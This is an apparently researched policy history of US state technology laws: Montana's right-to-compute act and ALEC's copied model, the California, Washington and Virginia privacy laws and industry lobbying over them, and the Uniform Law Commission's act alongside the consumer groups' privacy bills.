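Montana acted on the right to compute before ALEC did. In 2023, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). His Senate Bill 212 extended the principle to computing in general. In *right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault credit the bill's success to Tanner Avery and his colleagues at the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, and describe its support as broadly bipartisan. The Senate passed the bill on 1 March 2025 and the House on 28 March, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and the governor signed it on 16 April.

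The law covers restrictions by any unit of state or local government, including permits and administrative practices. "Computational resources" takes in hardware, software, algorithms, networks and nearly anything else that processes information. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a government action that restricts people's ability to own or use these resources for lawful purposes, and so infringes their rights to property and free expression, has to meet three conditions:

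- It serves a compelling interest, meaning one "of the highest order in protecting the public".
- It is demonstrably necessary, and less restrictive means could not achieve the same end.
- It is narrowly tailored, so that it does not catch much conduct unrelated to that interest.

American courts call this kind of test *strict scrutiny* and mostly reserve it for laws that restrict fundamental rights, such as free speech. An ordinary business regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and courts rarely strike one of these down. Governments often fail strict scrutiny, so the act makes rules about computing harder to defend in court.

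It names four examples of compelling interests: risk policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure, fraud and deception, harm from knowingly distributed deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres. A county that limited the noise from a data centre's cooling fans would probably be safe. If it banned data centres altogether, it would have to explain why limits on noise, water and light were not enough.

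The act's reach is uncertain, partly because a court could read the phrase about infringing fundamental rights in two ways. The phrase could require a company to prove an infringement first, or it could describe every restriction on computing. The act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal or override it with another statute, though cities, counties and state agencies cannot. New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment in 2025 that would have bound the legislature too, but the state's House killed it, as Barkley and Chinault recount.

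The act places one duty on users of AI. When an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the organisation using it must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan written to satisfy federal requirements also counts. Zolnikov's bill originally required organisations to be able to shut such systems down, but legislators replaced that requirement with the policy. Western Montana News described the law as including a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews, but the enacted text contains neither.

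The remaining requirement is light. The organisation writes its policy after it has deployed the system, and the act sets no deadline or penalty and does not require anyone to file the policy with the state. The duty applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The act exempts narrow procedural tasks, cybersecurity tools and chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content.

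### ALEC's version and the bills that followed

The text of ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's opening recitals, legal test, examples of compelling interests and definition of computational resources almost word for word. The shared passages are long and unusual enough to prove copying, though not to show who copied whom. Other details indicate that Montana's law came first. ALEC's version has no section on critical infrastructure, yet its list of compelling interests still includes ensuring that AI-controlled facilities develop "a risk management policy". In Montana's act, that example matches a duty in another section, and the duty took that form only when legislators dropped the shutdown requirement. ALEC also tells states to place the act among their laws on government actions that affect private property, which is where Montana put it. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’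 Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* also treats the model as a near-identical successor to the Montana law.

ALEC thus turned one state's statute into a template, with blanks for another state's name and constitution, that it can distribute through its network. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, refers legislators to both the Montana law and the ALEC model in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026).

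Bills in other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's HB 1124 copies the distinctive finding that property rights "also embody" a right to technological tools, and adds the state's right to privacy. The wording could have come from Montana or from ALEC. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, by ALEC's advocacy affiliate ALEC Action, describes the bill as building on the ALEC model. The bill ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

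In Ohio, Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced HB 392 in July 2025. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) records, but the full House had not passed it by late July. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* words its definitions differently from Montana's law, so a simple search for matching text could miss the connection. But it requires risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure, as Montana's law does and ALEC's model does not, which suggests that its drafters worked from Montana's law. South Carolina's H. 4657, which the Palmetto Promise Institute advocated, has the same requirement and was still pending in spring 2026.

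ALEC has adopted other model acts on AI:

- The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) would create a state AI office, take inventories of how agencies use AI and which rules already cover it, and let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules. R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* compares the testing programme to one already running in Utah, so here too ALEC's text resembles an existing state law.
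- The Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act would confirm that existing discrimination law applies whatever technology someone uses.
- The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, the bill that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted, would stop states from taxing AI less favourably than other technologies.

None of the three is known to have become law under ALEC's title. ALEC's State AI Policy Toolkit, published in March 2026, contains seven model proposals in all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

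### The dispute over local control

Supporters of these acts argue that AI companies face too many different rules, written too fast. In 2024, R Street cited a legislative tracking system that listed 762 AI measures pending in 45 states, and a small company cannot easily follow them all. A common text would help if states adopted it without changes, but the Ohio and New Hampshire bills already differ from Montana's law. ALEC Action makes a stronger argument about the burden of proof: governments should have to point to evidence of a real threat and address the illegal conduct behind it, instead of making people show that a technology is acceptable. Barkley and Chinault add that the act leaves laws against fraud and other crimes in place.

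That burden is also the main objection to the acts. A government that has to prove necessity may be unable to act until the harm has happened, a serious drawback for a technology whose worst risks are still ahead. Many frontier AI laws apply above a set amount of computing power, and the burden could also expose such rules to challenge in court. Supporters disagree about the exceptions. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* opposed an exception for public nuisances because hostile local governments could use it against data centres after they are built. Montana's law and ALEC's model both include that exception.

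In Montana the act has mostly mattered to local governments trying to control data centres. When Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval by two-thirds of county voters. Yellowstone County's commissioners could not tell whether the act allowed them to regulate the project. Their chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

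A court may soon decide whether a city ordinance passes the test in Montana's right-to-compute act. In October 2026 Missoula's city council broadened its definition of a data centre to close what staff called a loophole (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI, a company founded in the city, sued on 4 November, arguing that the ordinance prevents it from expanding and fails the act's test. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group, represents the company through the Big Sky Legal Project (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The project's web page is on the site of the Frontier Institute, the think tank that campaigned for the act.

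## California's privacy initiative and the Virginia privacy template

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, wrote a privacy law that could go straight to California's voters, without the willing legislator that Montana's right-to-compute act needed. In 2018 he used the prospect of a vote to make the legislature pass a privacy law. Technology companies later helped write a milder bill in Washington State. It failed there four years running, but a very similar bill became law in Virginia in 2021. Most states with broad privacy laws have since based them on Virginia's text or on a law derived from it.

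### A law written for the ballot

Mactaggart has said his interest in privacy began when a Google engineer told him how alarmed people would be if they knew what the company knew about them. He drafted the measure with Rick Arney, a finance executive who had once worked for the legislature, and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA officer and congressional lawyer. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, also helped. They filed it in autumn 2017.

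Under the initiative, Californians could ask a business what kinds of data it collected about them and who bought that data, and could tell the business to stop selling it. Anyone could sue over a violation and collect at least $1,000 without proving a financial loss. The legislature could amend the law only with a 70 per cent vote in each house.

The campaign needed 365,880 valid signatures and turned in roughly 629,000 in May 2018. Mactaggart spent about $3 million of his own money on the effort. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had each given $200,000 to a committee opposing the measure. Facebook stopped supporting the committee in April, weeks after newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users.

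A 2014 state law lets an initiative's sponsors withdraw it until the secretary of state certifies it for the ballot. In 2018 certification was due on 28 June. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law first. Assembly member Ed Chau and Senator Robert Hertzberg negotiated the terms, and on 21 June they put the new text into AB 375, Chau's stalled bill about internet providers. Both houses passed it on 28 June with no votes against. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

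The bargain changed who could enforce the law. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), people can sue only over certain data breaches, and the attorney general originally enforced everything else. The legislature could also amend the act by an ordinary majority. In return, Mactaggart was guaranteed a law without an expensive campaign, and consumers got some rights that the initiative lacked, including the right to have a business delete their data. Ross thought Mactaggart had given up too much.

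Legislators had little room to bargain further, because defeating the bill would have sent the stricter measure to the voters. Amazon did not want the law. "We strongly prefer no regulation," its policy staff wrote in an internal document that year, according to Reuters, adding that they would otherwise seek amendments to narrow any new requirements. In a later strategy document, the company wrote that such laws had "caught us by surprise".

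The advocacy group Color of Change wrote in *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws* (2025) that California's rules came from a proposed ballot question and "not through industry lobbying". That describes the draft's origin but omits the concession on lawsuits, which companies badly wanted.

The legislature had to correct a law written in a week, and business groups used the 2019 session to seek wider exemptions. Mactaggart concluded that a law the legislature could freely amend would not last, so he returned to the ballot. His second initiative, Proposition 24, passed in November 2020 with 56 per cent of the vote. It created an agency to enforce the act, gave people the right to correct their data and limit the use of sensitive data, and extended the opt-out to data shared for targeted advertising, even when no one pays for the data.

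Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the act by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. The legislature can easily strengthen the act, but courts could strike down an attempt to weaken it. Some privacy advocates still opposed the measure. Ross campaigned against it, and the ACLU's California affiliates objected that businesses could charge more to customers who refused to share their data. The text was also more than fifty pages long, so few voters could have read it closely.

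### The Washington Privacy Act

Washington State's bill began in the legislature, with heavy help from Microsoft. Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat, introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019. It borrowed from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which separates a *controller*, the business that decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data for the controller. Microsoft had already extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide, so it would have spent less than many of its rivals to comply with a similar state law.

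*Laboratories of Capture*, a critical study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland published by the political reform group Issue One, reports that Microsoft president Brad Smith telephoned legislators to win support and that the company's policy director, Ryan Harkins, marked up the final draft and crossed out sections he disliked. Microsoft's reported lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to just over $1 million in 2019. Those totals cover all of the company's lobbying there, so the markings on the draft are better evidence of its influence on this bill.

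The bill repeatedly failed over enforcement. The state attorney general's office wanted people to be able to sue, but the Senate's version did not allow it. In 2019 the bill passed the Senate almost unanimously and died in the House. In 2020 both houses passed versions, but the House had added a right to sue, and negotiators could not agree. The Senate passed another version in 2021, but the House never voted on it. Another attempt failed in 2022. In *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, an investigation for the news site The Markup, Feathers and Ng (2022) report that local privacy groups fought the bill throughout.

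By 2021 Washington State had produced a detailed, heavily negotiated privacy bill that no state had yet enacted. A legislature that copied the Senate's version also adopted its position on lawsuits, which Washington's House had refused to accept.

### How the text reached Virginia

David Marsden introduced his bill in the Virginia Senate in January 2021, and Governor Ralph Northam signed it as the Consumer Data Protection Act on 2 March. The bill's quick passage helped the companies. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center, told Reuters that consumer advocates had learned of the bill only shortly before it passed.

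The evidence that Amazon supplied the text comes mainly from Marsden. He told Reuters that Meade Spotts, an Amazon contract lobbyist, gave him the bill. He said Amazon approached him because he had already helped pass another bill the company drafted, on delivery robots: "You stick with the horse that's working with you, I guess." He also told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. Marsden had little reason to invent this, since it embarrassed him. Spotts did not answer Reuters' requests for comment. Amazon declined to discuss the drafting but said it supported the law because it gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers.

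Documents support parts of this account. A 2014 Amazon paper named Marsden as a politician to cultivate. According to Zeng and colleagues, lobbying reports show the company paid Spotts' firm $144,000 between May 2019 and April 2021. Recordings of a Senate hearing show Amazon's policy manager and Microsoft's Harkins testifying in favour. None of these records shows who wrote any particular clause. Reuters did not print Amazon's draft, so its readers could not tell how much Marsden and his colleagues changed it.

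Microsoft's role in the Virginia law is less certain. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* repeats a report by the news site Protocol that Amazon wrote the bill with Microsoft's input. The wording of the law shows that its drafters used the Washington bill or something very close to it. But anyone could have downloaded that bill, so the overlap alone does not show that Microsoft supplied it.

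Marsden also relied on Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that publishes comparisons of state privacy bills, to answer legislators' technical questions. Amazon had referred him to the group as a "neutral resource" and told him that it helped fund the group. Gray told Reuters that the group works independently and that Amazon was one of more than 200 donors. Zeng and colleagues found that Marsden mentioned "some corporate funding" at a committee hearing but did not name Amazon. After the law passed, a ten-member committee advised on implementing it. Its members included Gray and two people with ties to industry groups, but no one from a consumer or privacy group.

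Marsden defended the process. Before the bill, he said, consumers "had nothing", and "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". He was right that no rival draft was close to passing in Virginia, but the Uniform Law Commission and several consumer groups were working on their own privacy bills. Advocates did not know about the Virginia bill, so they could hardly have offered an alternative to it.

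### One definition in three texts

The definition of a sale shows what Virginia kept from Washington and what it changed. Each text below lets people opt out of the sale of their data, so the definition determines how much that right covers.

| Text | A sale is the ... | Does trading data for a service count? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Privacy Act, 2020 Senate bill | "exchange of personal data for monetary or other valuable consideration" | Yes |
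| Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, 2021 | "exchange of personal data for monetary consideration" | No |
| Connecticut Data Privacy Act, 2022 | "exchange of personal data for monetary or other valuable consideration" | Yes |

In all three, the definition continues "by the controller to a third party". The usual wording is to exchange something "with" someone, so the odd "to" is a good sign that the drafters worked from a common text. The phrase "other valuable consideration" appeared earlier in California's 2018 act.

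Websites often trade data for services. In 2022 California's attorney general fined the cosmetics retailer Sephora $1.2 million in a case about such a trade. Sephora had let other companies track its online customers in return for advertising and analytics services. California treated that as a sale. It would not have been a sale under Virginia's definition, because no one paid money for the data. Virginians can separately opt out of targeted advertising, but that covers only some of the same activity.

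Marsden did not tell reporters who chose the narrower definition of a sale. It may not have originated with Amazon, since Washington's 2019 bill had also defined a sale narrowly. Utah, Iowa, Indiana and Kentucky later followed Virginia's definition. Texas, Montana and New Jersey used the wider wording, so a law based on Virginia's can still give people noticeably more control.

### The later states

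In June 2026 the law blog Byte Back (2026) listed 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, including four that had just passed them (Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont). Some counts total 23 because they leave out Florida, whose law mainly covers very large companies.

The number of state laws that follow Virginia's depends on how closely they must resemble it. At a congressional hearing that month, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that 21 of the 22 state laws she counted had the "same core structure", according to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. The exception is almost certainly California. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes all four of the year's new laws as generally Virginia-style. By this broad measure, 23 of the 24 laws follow Virginia's.

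Color of Change used a narrower test in 2025 and classified 17 laws as "industry-drafted". It excluded Maryland, whose law has the same basic structure but much stricter limits on collecting data. Even 17 is probably too high if the label means companies wrote the text, because legislators in several of those states copied an enacted law and then negotiated changes.

The family has three main branches:

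- Virginia's own text, which Kentucky and several other states followed closely.
- Utah's weaker version of 2022. Senator Kirk Cullimore told Feathers and Ng that it began in late 2019, when a constituent who represented technology companies in California telephoned him and then sent suggested wording. Anton van Seventer, a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, later helped present a revised text at a hearing. The coalition's members include Amazon, Google and Meta.
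- Connecticut's stronger version, also from 2022. A 2020 bill there would have let people sue, and its author recalled a hearing room full of lobbyists. Senator James Maroney then negotiated a compromise with the coalition's Andrew Kingman. Consumer Reports supported the compromise only because it feared something weaker, according to Zeng and colleagues.

Enforcement has changed least. According to JD Supra's *Privacy in Bloom*, Oklahoma's new law gives the attorney general sole enforcement authority, allows companies 30 days to correct a violation, and sets a maximum penalty of $7,500 per violation. Virginia adopted the same terms in 2021, and some of the 2026 chatbot bills have similar ones.

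The law firm Constangy's *Back to the Future, Part II* argues that other states avoided California's law because it drew on the GDPR and seemed too burdensome for business. The concern about burdens is plausible, but the GDPR's influence can't be the reason, because it was Virginia's law, not California's, that took the categories of controller and processor from the GDPR. Virginia's law was also shorter, and a legislature could adopt it without creating a new agency.

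### Consistency and its price

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, calls the Virginia family the "Consensus Privacy Approach". In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (2026), its senior vice president Jordan Crenshaw says twenty states have enacted it, with nine Democratic and eleven Republican governors signing the bills. A company that serves customers in all of these states can build one system for requests to see, delete or move data. Crenshaw contrasts this with California, citing an estimate that a recent set of privacy regulations there will cost businesses at least $4.8 billion over ten years.

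The Chamber also defends leaving enforcement to public officials. Crenshaw points to more than 4,000 lawsuits that apply old wiretapping laws to ordinary website tools. State officials do bring cases. Texas, for example, sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025 over its collection of drivers' location data.

Consistency is the strongest argument for the template, but that argument weakens as states amend their laws. Goodloe told Congress that states had made about 30 amendments and that the common structure was at risk of "unraveling". Delaware, for instance, banned most sales of sensitive data in September 2026 over the advertising industry's opposition, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). The bipartisan votes are weaker evidence than they look, because many of those legislators never got to vote on a stricter bill.

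Critics care most about *data minimisation*, a limit on how much data a company may collect. In most states that follow Virginia, a company may collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can often collect more by disclosing more. Maryland limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the product or service the customer asked for. EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG gave eight of 19 state laws an F and none an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026). The grades reflect the advocates' priorities, including the right to sue.

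There is good evidence that lobbyists used Virginia's law against stronger bills. In Hawaii, Feathers and Ng found public comments in which the State Privacy and Security Coalition asked legislators to kill a privacy bill because it did not follow Virginia's law closely enough. In Minnesota, the Internet Association, a trade group, urged legislators to "mirror" Virginia. In 2021, when Alaska's legislators were considering a bill with stronger enforcement, they received letters recommending Virginia's law. The next year Microsoft's Harkins gave a House committee a 30-minute presentation on privacy, and the bill went no further.

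Montana offers the clearest sign that the companies could have accepted stronger privacy laws than they asked for. Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican senator behind the right-to-compute act, was also working on a privacy bill. According to Color of Change, he discovered that lobbyists were pressing for Utah's version in Montana while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. He held out, and Montana passed a law closer to Connecticut's.

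It is harder to say how many stronger laws the lobbying prevented. Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two of their trade groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills. Many states do not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they work on, and the reporters concluded that nobody could measure the campaign's effect. Some of the stronger bills might have failed anyway. Vermont's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have let people sue some large data companies, and Morgan Lewis describes the state's 2026 law as Virginia-style.

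Massachusetts may yet go further. Its House voted 146–0 in June 2026 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and allow some private lawsuits, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). In *Voters rejected Big Tech's agenda. MA lawmakers should too*, published after the November elections, the ACLU of Massachusetts was still asking legislators to finish passing the bill.

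### The template in Congress

House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would set a national privacy standard and override state privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026). LaCasse reports that its drafters based it largely on Kentucky's law. Much of its approach therefore goes back through Virginia's law to the bill that Amazon gave Marsden. Like Virginia's law, the SECURE Data Act has no private right of action.

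The bill would preempt state laws "related to" its subject. Crenshaw prefers that phrase to the narrower "covered by" in an earlier federal bill, because courts would read "related to" as replacing state rules even on matters the federal law does not address in detail. States could then no longer adopt stricter rules, as Maryland and Delaware have. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the June hearing that the bill was "weaker than the weakest state law". The Chamber disputes this and points to provisions that many states lack, such as a national register of data brokers and a consent rule for data about children under sixteen.

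California has the most to lose, since its voters approved its law and barred the state legislature from weakening it, a restriction that does not bind Congress. On the day of the hearing, the agency that Proposition 24 created joined a coalition of 18 state attorneys general in opposing the bill.

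## The Uniform Personal Data Protection Act and the consumer groups' privacy bills

In early 2021, while Virginia's legislators were passing the bill that Amazon had given David Marsden, other drafters were working on state privacy laws. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) approved its Uniform Personal Data Protection Act that July, but no state has enacted it. Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote stricter bills. Their central rule, that a company may collect only the data it needs to provide what a customer asked for, became law in Maryland in 2024. Vermont's legislature passed a similar rule that year, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2026 the state enacted a law much closer to what companies wanted.

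### How the ULC's act works

The ULC's drafters thought it largely wasteful to ask for people's consent when a company was only doing what its customers expected. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* (2021) therefore sorts uses of personal data into three categories:

- A *compatible* practice fits people's ordinary expectations or is likely to benefit them substantially. The company needs no consent.
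- An *incompatible* practice is anything else that the act does not prohibit, such as an app selling users' data to firms that invent new kinds of credit score. The company must give notice and a chance to refuse. For sensitive data, such as a medical diagnosis, it needs express consent in a signed record.
- A *prohibited* practice is likely to cause specific and significant harm, such as financial loss or harassment, or leaves data without reasonable security. Consent does not make it lawful.

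The act lists some practices as compatible, including completing a sale and preventing fraud. It gives six factors to weigh in deciding whether other practices are compatible: the person's relationship with the company, the type of transaction, the nature of the data, the risk of harm, the safeguards, and how far the practice serves the person's interests.

Suppose an online shop records that a customer looked at running shoes, and wants to advertise them to that customer on a news site. The six factors don't clearly settle whether it may. The customer has dealt with the shop, and an interest in shoes reveals little, but many people would not expect the shop's records to follow them to another site. A separate clause allows the shop to use the data for targeted advertising, and to pass it to an advertising company if it first removes direct identifiers such as the customer's name and email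 address. The shop can leave in a code that identifies the customer's browser, which is often all the advertising company needs. The customer cannot opt out, though they could under Virginia's law.

Selling the same record to marketers with the customer's name attached would usually be incompatible, so the shop would have to offer the customer a chance to refuse. The same normally applies if the shop uses the record to quote that customer a higher price. The drafters had in mind "sucker lists", which pick out customers who will accept worse terms. The permitted advertising also becomes incompatible if the shop routinely does it without disclosing it in its privacy policy.

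The Uniform Personal Data Protection Act gives people a right to one free copy of their data a year and lets them ask for corrections, but only from the company that collected the data from them. That company must make a reasonable effort to have others correct the data it passed on. A data broker that never dealt with the person does not have to give them a copy.

The act gives people no right to have their data deleted. Its drafters argued that companies often have good reasons to keep records and that nobody can easily guarantee that all of a person's data is gone. They also feared a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Edwards (2022), in *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act No State Should Adopt*, answered that the Supreme Court case they cited, *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, concerned a law aimed at particular speakers and content. She added that the deletion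 rights in California and Virginia had not faced a constitutional challenge.

In one respect the act reaches further than Virginia's law, which exempts small firms. The ULC's text covers a business of any size once it uses personal data for anything other than compatible practices.

An industry can also work out detailed rules, called *voluntary consensus standards*, with consumers and public-interest groups. If the attorney general finds that the process was fair and the standard fits the act, a company that follows the standard complies with the act. The drafters insisted that this was different from self-regulation. They also acknowledged that writing a standard can be expensive, so consumer groups would probably find it harder than companies to take part.

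The act relies on each state's existing consumer protection law for enforcement, and some of those laws let individuals sue. The final text puts the sentence barring private suits in brackets, which means a state may leave it out. The ULC thus left the states to decide whether to allow private suits, one of the most disputed questions in privacy law, although the act's purpose was uniformity.

### Criticism from businesses and consumer groups

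The drafting committee began work in 2019 under Harvey Perlman of Nebraska, with the law professor Jane Bambauer as reporter. Perlman told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the committee changed course between its first and second drafts because it reasoned that an act with lower compliance costs could cover more businesses "without incurring too much objection" and so give consumers more protection overall. The ULC approved the act by 52 votes to 1.

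Days before the vote, the National Association of Realtors and more than forty other business organisations still objected in a letter to the commission. According to NAR's summary, *Coalition Letter to the Uniform Law Commission* (2021), they welcomed many of the substantive changes but warned that some states had already rejected similar enforcement provisions. A state could meet that objection by adopting the optional ban on private suits, but because the ban was optional, companies could not count on the same rule in every state.

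Consumer groups attacked nearly everything else. In *The Uniform Law Commission's "Privacy Bill" Fails to Protect Privacy*, EPIC's Schroeder (2022) wrote that the act did little more than give people access to their data, and did even that poorly. The digital rights group EFF called the act "weak, confusing, and toothless". On the TeachPrivacy blog, the law professor Daniel Solove compared it to bilge water.

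The consumer groups' most damaging criticism was that the act exempted targeted advertising, one of the main practices that had led people to want privacy laws. They also objected that a company could refuse to serve anyone who withheld consent to an incompatible practice, and that the company would make the first judgement about what its customers expected, in a risk assessment that the act keeps confidential.

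Solove's belief that the ULC had excluded a diverse range of views is doubtful, since the Future of Privacy Forum took part as an observer and the ULC published outside comments on its drafts from 2019. Solove, who had been a reporter on the American Law Institute's privacy principles, compared the ULC's work with that project.

The ULC's supporters had a serious argument about cost. James McKay, chair of the District of Columbia Uniform Law Commission, wrote in its *Request for introduction of the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act of 2021* (2021) that the act would protect consumers without "onerous, and often impossible, burdens" on companies. He added that the threat of federal preemption had helped persuade the commissioners to take up the subject. Perlman said that a company already complying with an equally protective law, such as California's, would have nothing more to do. Roslyn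 Layton's *New Model Code for Personal Data Protection Is Better Than GDPR* praised the act for protecting consumers without overburdening business.

The two sides agreed on more than their language suggests. Consumer Reports' *The Uniform Law Commission privacy model bill is a disaster* accepted that companies should not need consent for strictly necessary uses, because constant pop-ups help nobody. The group objected to a flexible test that companies would apply to themselves. It wanted the law to specify acceptable uses and prohibit the rest.

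### Why no state enacted it

Legislators introduced the act only in the District of Columbia, Nebraska and Oklahoma. McKay, who made the request in the District, had sat on the drafting committee, and Nebraska was Perlman's home state. None of the three had adopted the act when Edwards wrote, more than a year after its approval, and no state adopted it later. By June 2026, every state with a comprehensive privacy law except California had one broadly like Virginia's. Nebraska passed its law in 2024 and Oklahoma in 2026.

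Weak protection alone cannot explain this, because Utah passed a law in 2022 that was weaker than Virginia's. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma legislator who disliked the ULC's act, told the IAPP that it might pass easily because businesses would welcome a weak law. But the omissions did make the act less attractive to legislators. A legislator who wanted credit for a privacy law could copy Virginia's text and offer voters a right to delete their data, with little political risk.

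The act was ready for the 2022 sessions, when only California, Virginia and Colorado had comprehensive laws, so it was not too late. The ULC's revised act on the online accounts of the dead had also followed a rival law in Virginia, yet more than forty states adopted it. Timing mattered mainly because the privacy act used unfamiliar concepts, such as two types of controller with different duties, when legislators already had other laws to copy. The Future of Privacy Forum predicted in July 2021 that these differences could slow its adoption. JD Supra later reported that many states were working from the Virginia and California models instead.

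The lack of business support probably mattered most. Consumer groups also opposed many Virginia-style bills, which passed because companies and trade associations campaigned for them state by state. The ULC had its commissioners, but no comparable lobbying campaign. Companies had supported the revised act on online accounts after the commissioners accepted their main demand, but this time they could get most of what they wanted from Virginia's law without negotiating with the ULC.

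### The consumer groups' bills

Consumer Reports already had its own bill when the ULC finished the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act. The *Model State Privacy Act* would limit the collection and sharing of data to what a company reasonably needs to run the service a person requested, so people would not have to find and use a series of opt-outs. They could also sue, and city and county attorneys could enforce the law.

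In 2022 a House committee voted 53–2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that companies, civil rights groups and consumer advocates had negotiated at length. Congress did not pass it, and in 2023 EPIC rewrote it as a state bill so that legislators could, as Fitzgerald put it, "take advantage of the outcome of those negotiations".

In September 2024 the two groups changed tactics and wrote a bill by editing Connecticut's privacy law, which companies often recommended to other states. EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act* (2024) explains that many legislators already knew the Connecticut text and that companies wanted consistency between states. The groups replaced Connecticut's rule on data collection with their own, banned the sale of sensitive data, and narrowed the exemptions for hospitals and banks. They added a private right of action but exempted small businesses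 from it. They called the bill a compromise and acknowledged that it was neither group's ideal law.

They compromised on advertising. Under this bill, the shop in the earlier example could advertise running shoes to its customer on its own site and, unless the customer had opted out, on a news site. But an advertising company could not combine the customer's browsing on many sites into a profile and use it to choose advertisements.

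### Maryland's law

Maryland passed its Online Data Privacy Act in spring 2024, months before the two groups published their joint bill, so the bill cannot have been the source of the law. The law partly influenced the bill instead. The groups cited Maryland's ban on targeted advertising to minors in support of their own proposed ban. In April 2025 they changed their test for whether a company knows that a user is a minor, and the new test matches Maryland's.

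The consumer groups' earlier work is a more plausible influence on Maryland's law. The law's general limit on collecting data closely follows the wording of the failed federal bill, which EPIC had already adapted for states. The resemblance does not show whether Maryland's legislators took the wording from EPIC's version or directly from the federal bill.

Maryland's rule is even stricter for sensitive data. A company may collect such data only when "strictly necessary" for what the customer requested, and may not sell it. But Maryland did not adopt the groups' position on lawsuits and left enforcement to the attorney general.

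Other states have since adopted parts of this approach. In a July letter to Massachusetts legislators, EPIC and Consumer Reports (2026) listed Maryland and New Jersey as banning all sales of sensitive data, and Oregon, Connecticut and even Virginia as banning some. Delaware banned most such sales in September. But legislators could have come up with these bans without either group's draft.

### Vermont's two attempts

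Vermont came closest to enacting the whole package. In 2024 its legislature passed H.121, which combined a limit on collection like Maryland's, a ban on selling sensitive data and a limited right to sue. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it that June, the first time a governor had vetoed a comprehensive privacy bill. Miller (2024) reported that Scott objected to the right to sue, the rules for children's services and the cost to small and mid-sized businesses. Scott suggested a law more like Connecticut's. The legislature failed to override the veto.

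The next year, Consumer Reports supported S.71, while the Vermont Chamber of Commerce supported a rival bill, S.93, according to Privacy Daily's *Consumer Groups Urges Vermont to Pass Stronger Privacy Bill Than Other States* (2025). S.71 survived, but legislators gradually removed its strongest provisions, and by April 2026 the right to sue was gone. EPIC supported that version because it still limited data collection and banned the sale of sensitive data, though Fitzgerald called dropping the right to sue a massive concession to the bill's opponents.

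The concession did not satisfy the advertising industry, which on 1 May attacked the bill in its *Letter in Opposition to Vermont S. 71* (2026). Later that month a new draft dropped the ban on selling sensitive data. Fitzgerald and Schwartz (2026), writing for the two consumer groups, told the House committee that passing this draft would be "worse than passing nothing at all". They had said much the same of the ULC's act, arguing that a weak law lets legislators claim to have solved the problem. The House voted 129–3 for the bill, and Scott signed it on 16 June.

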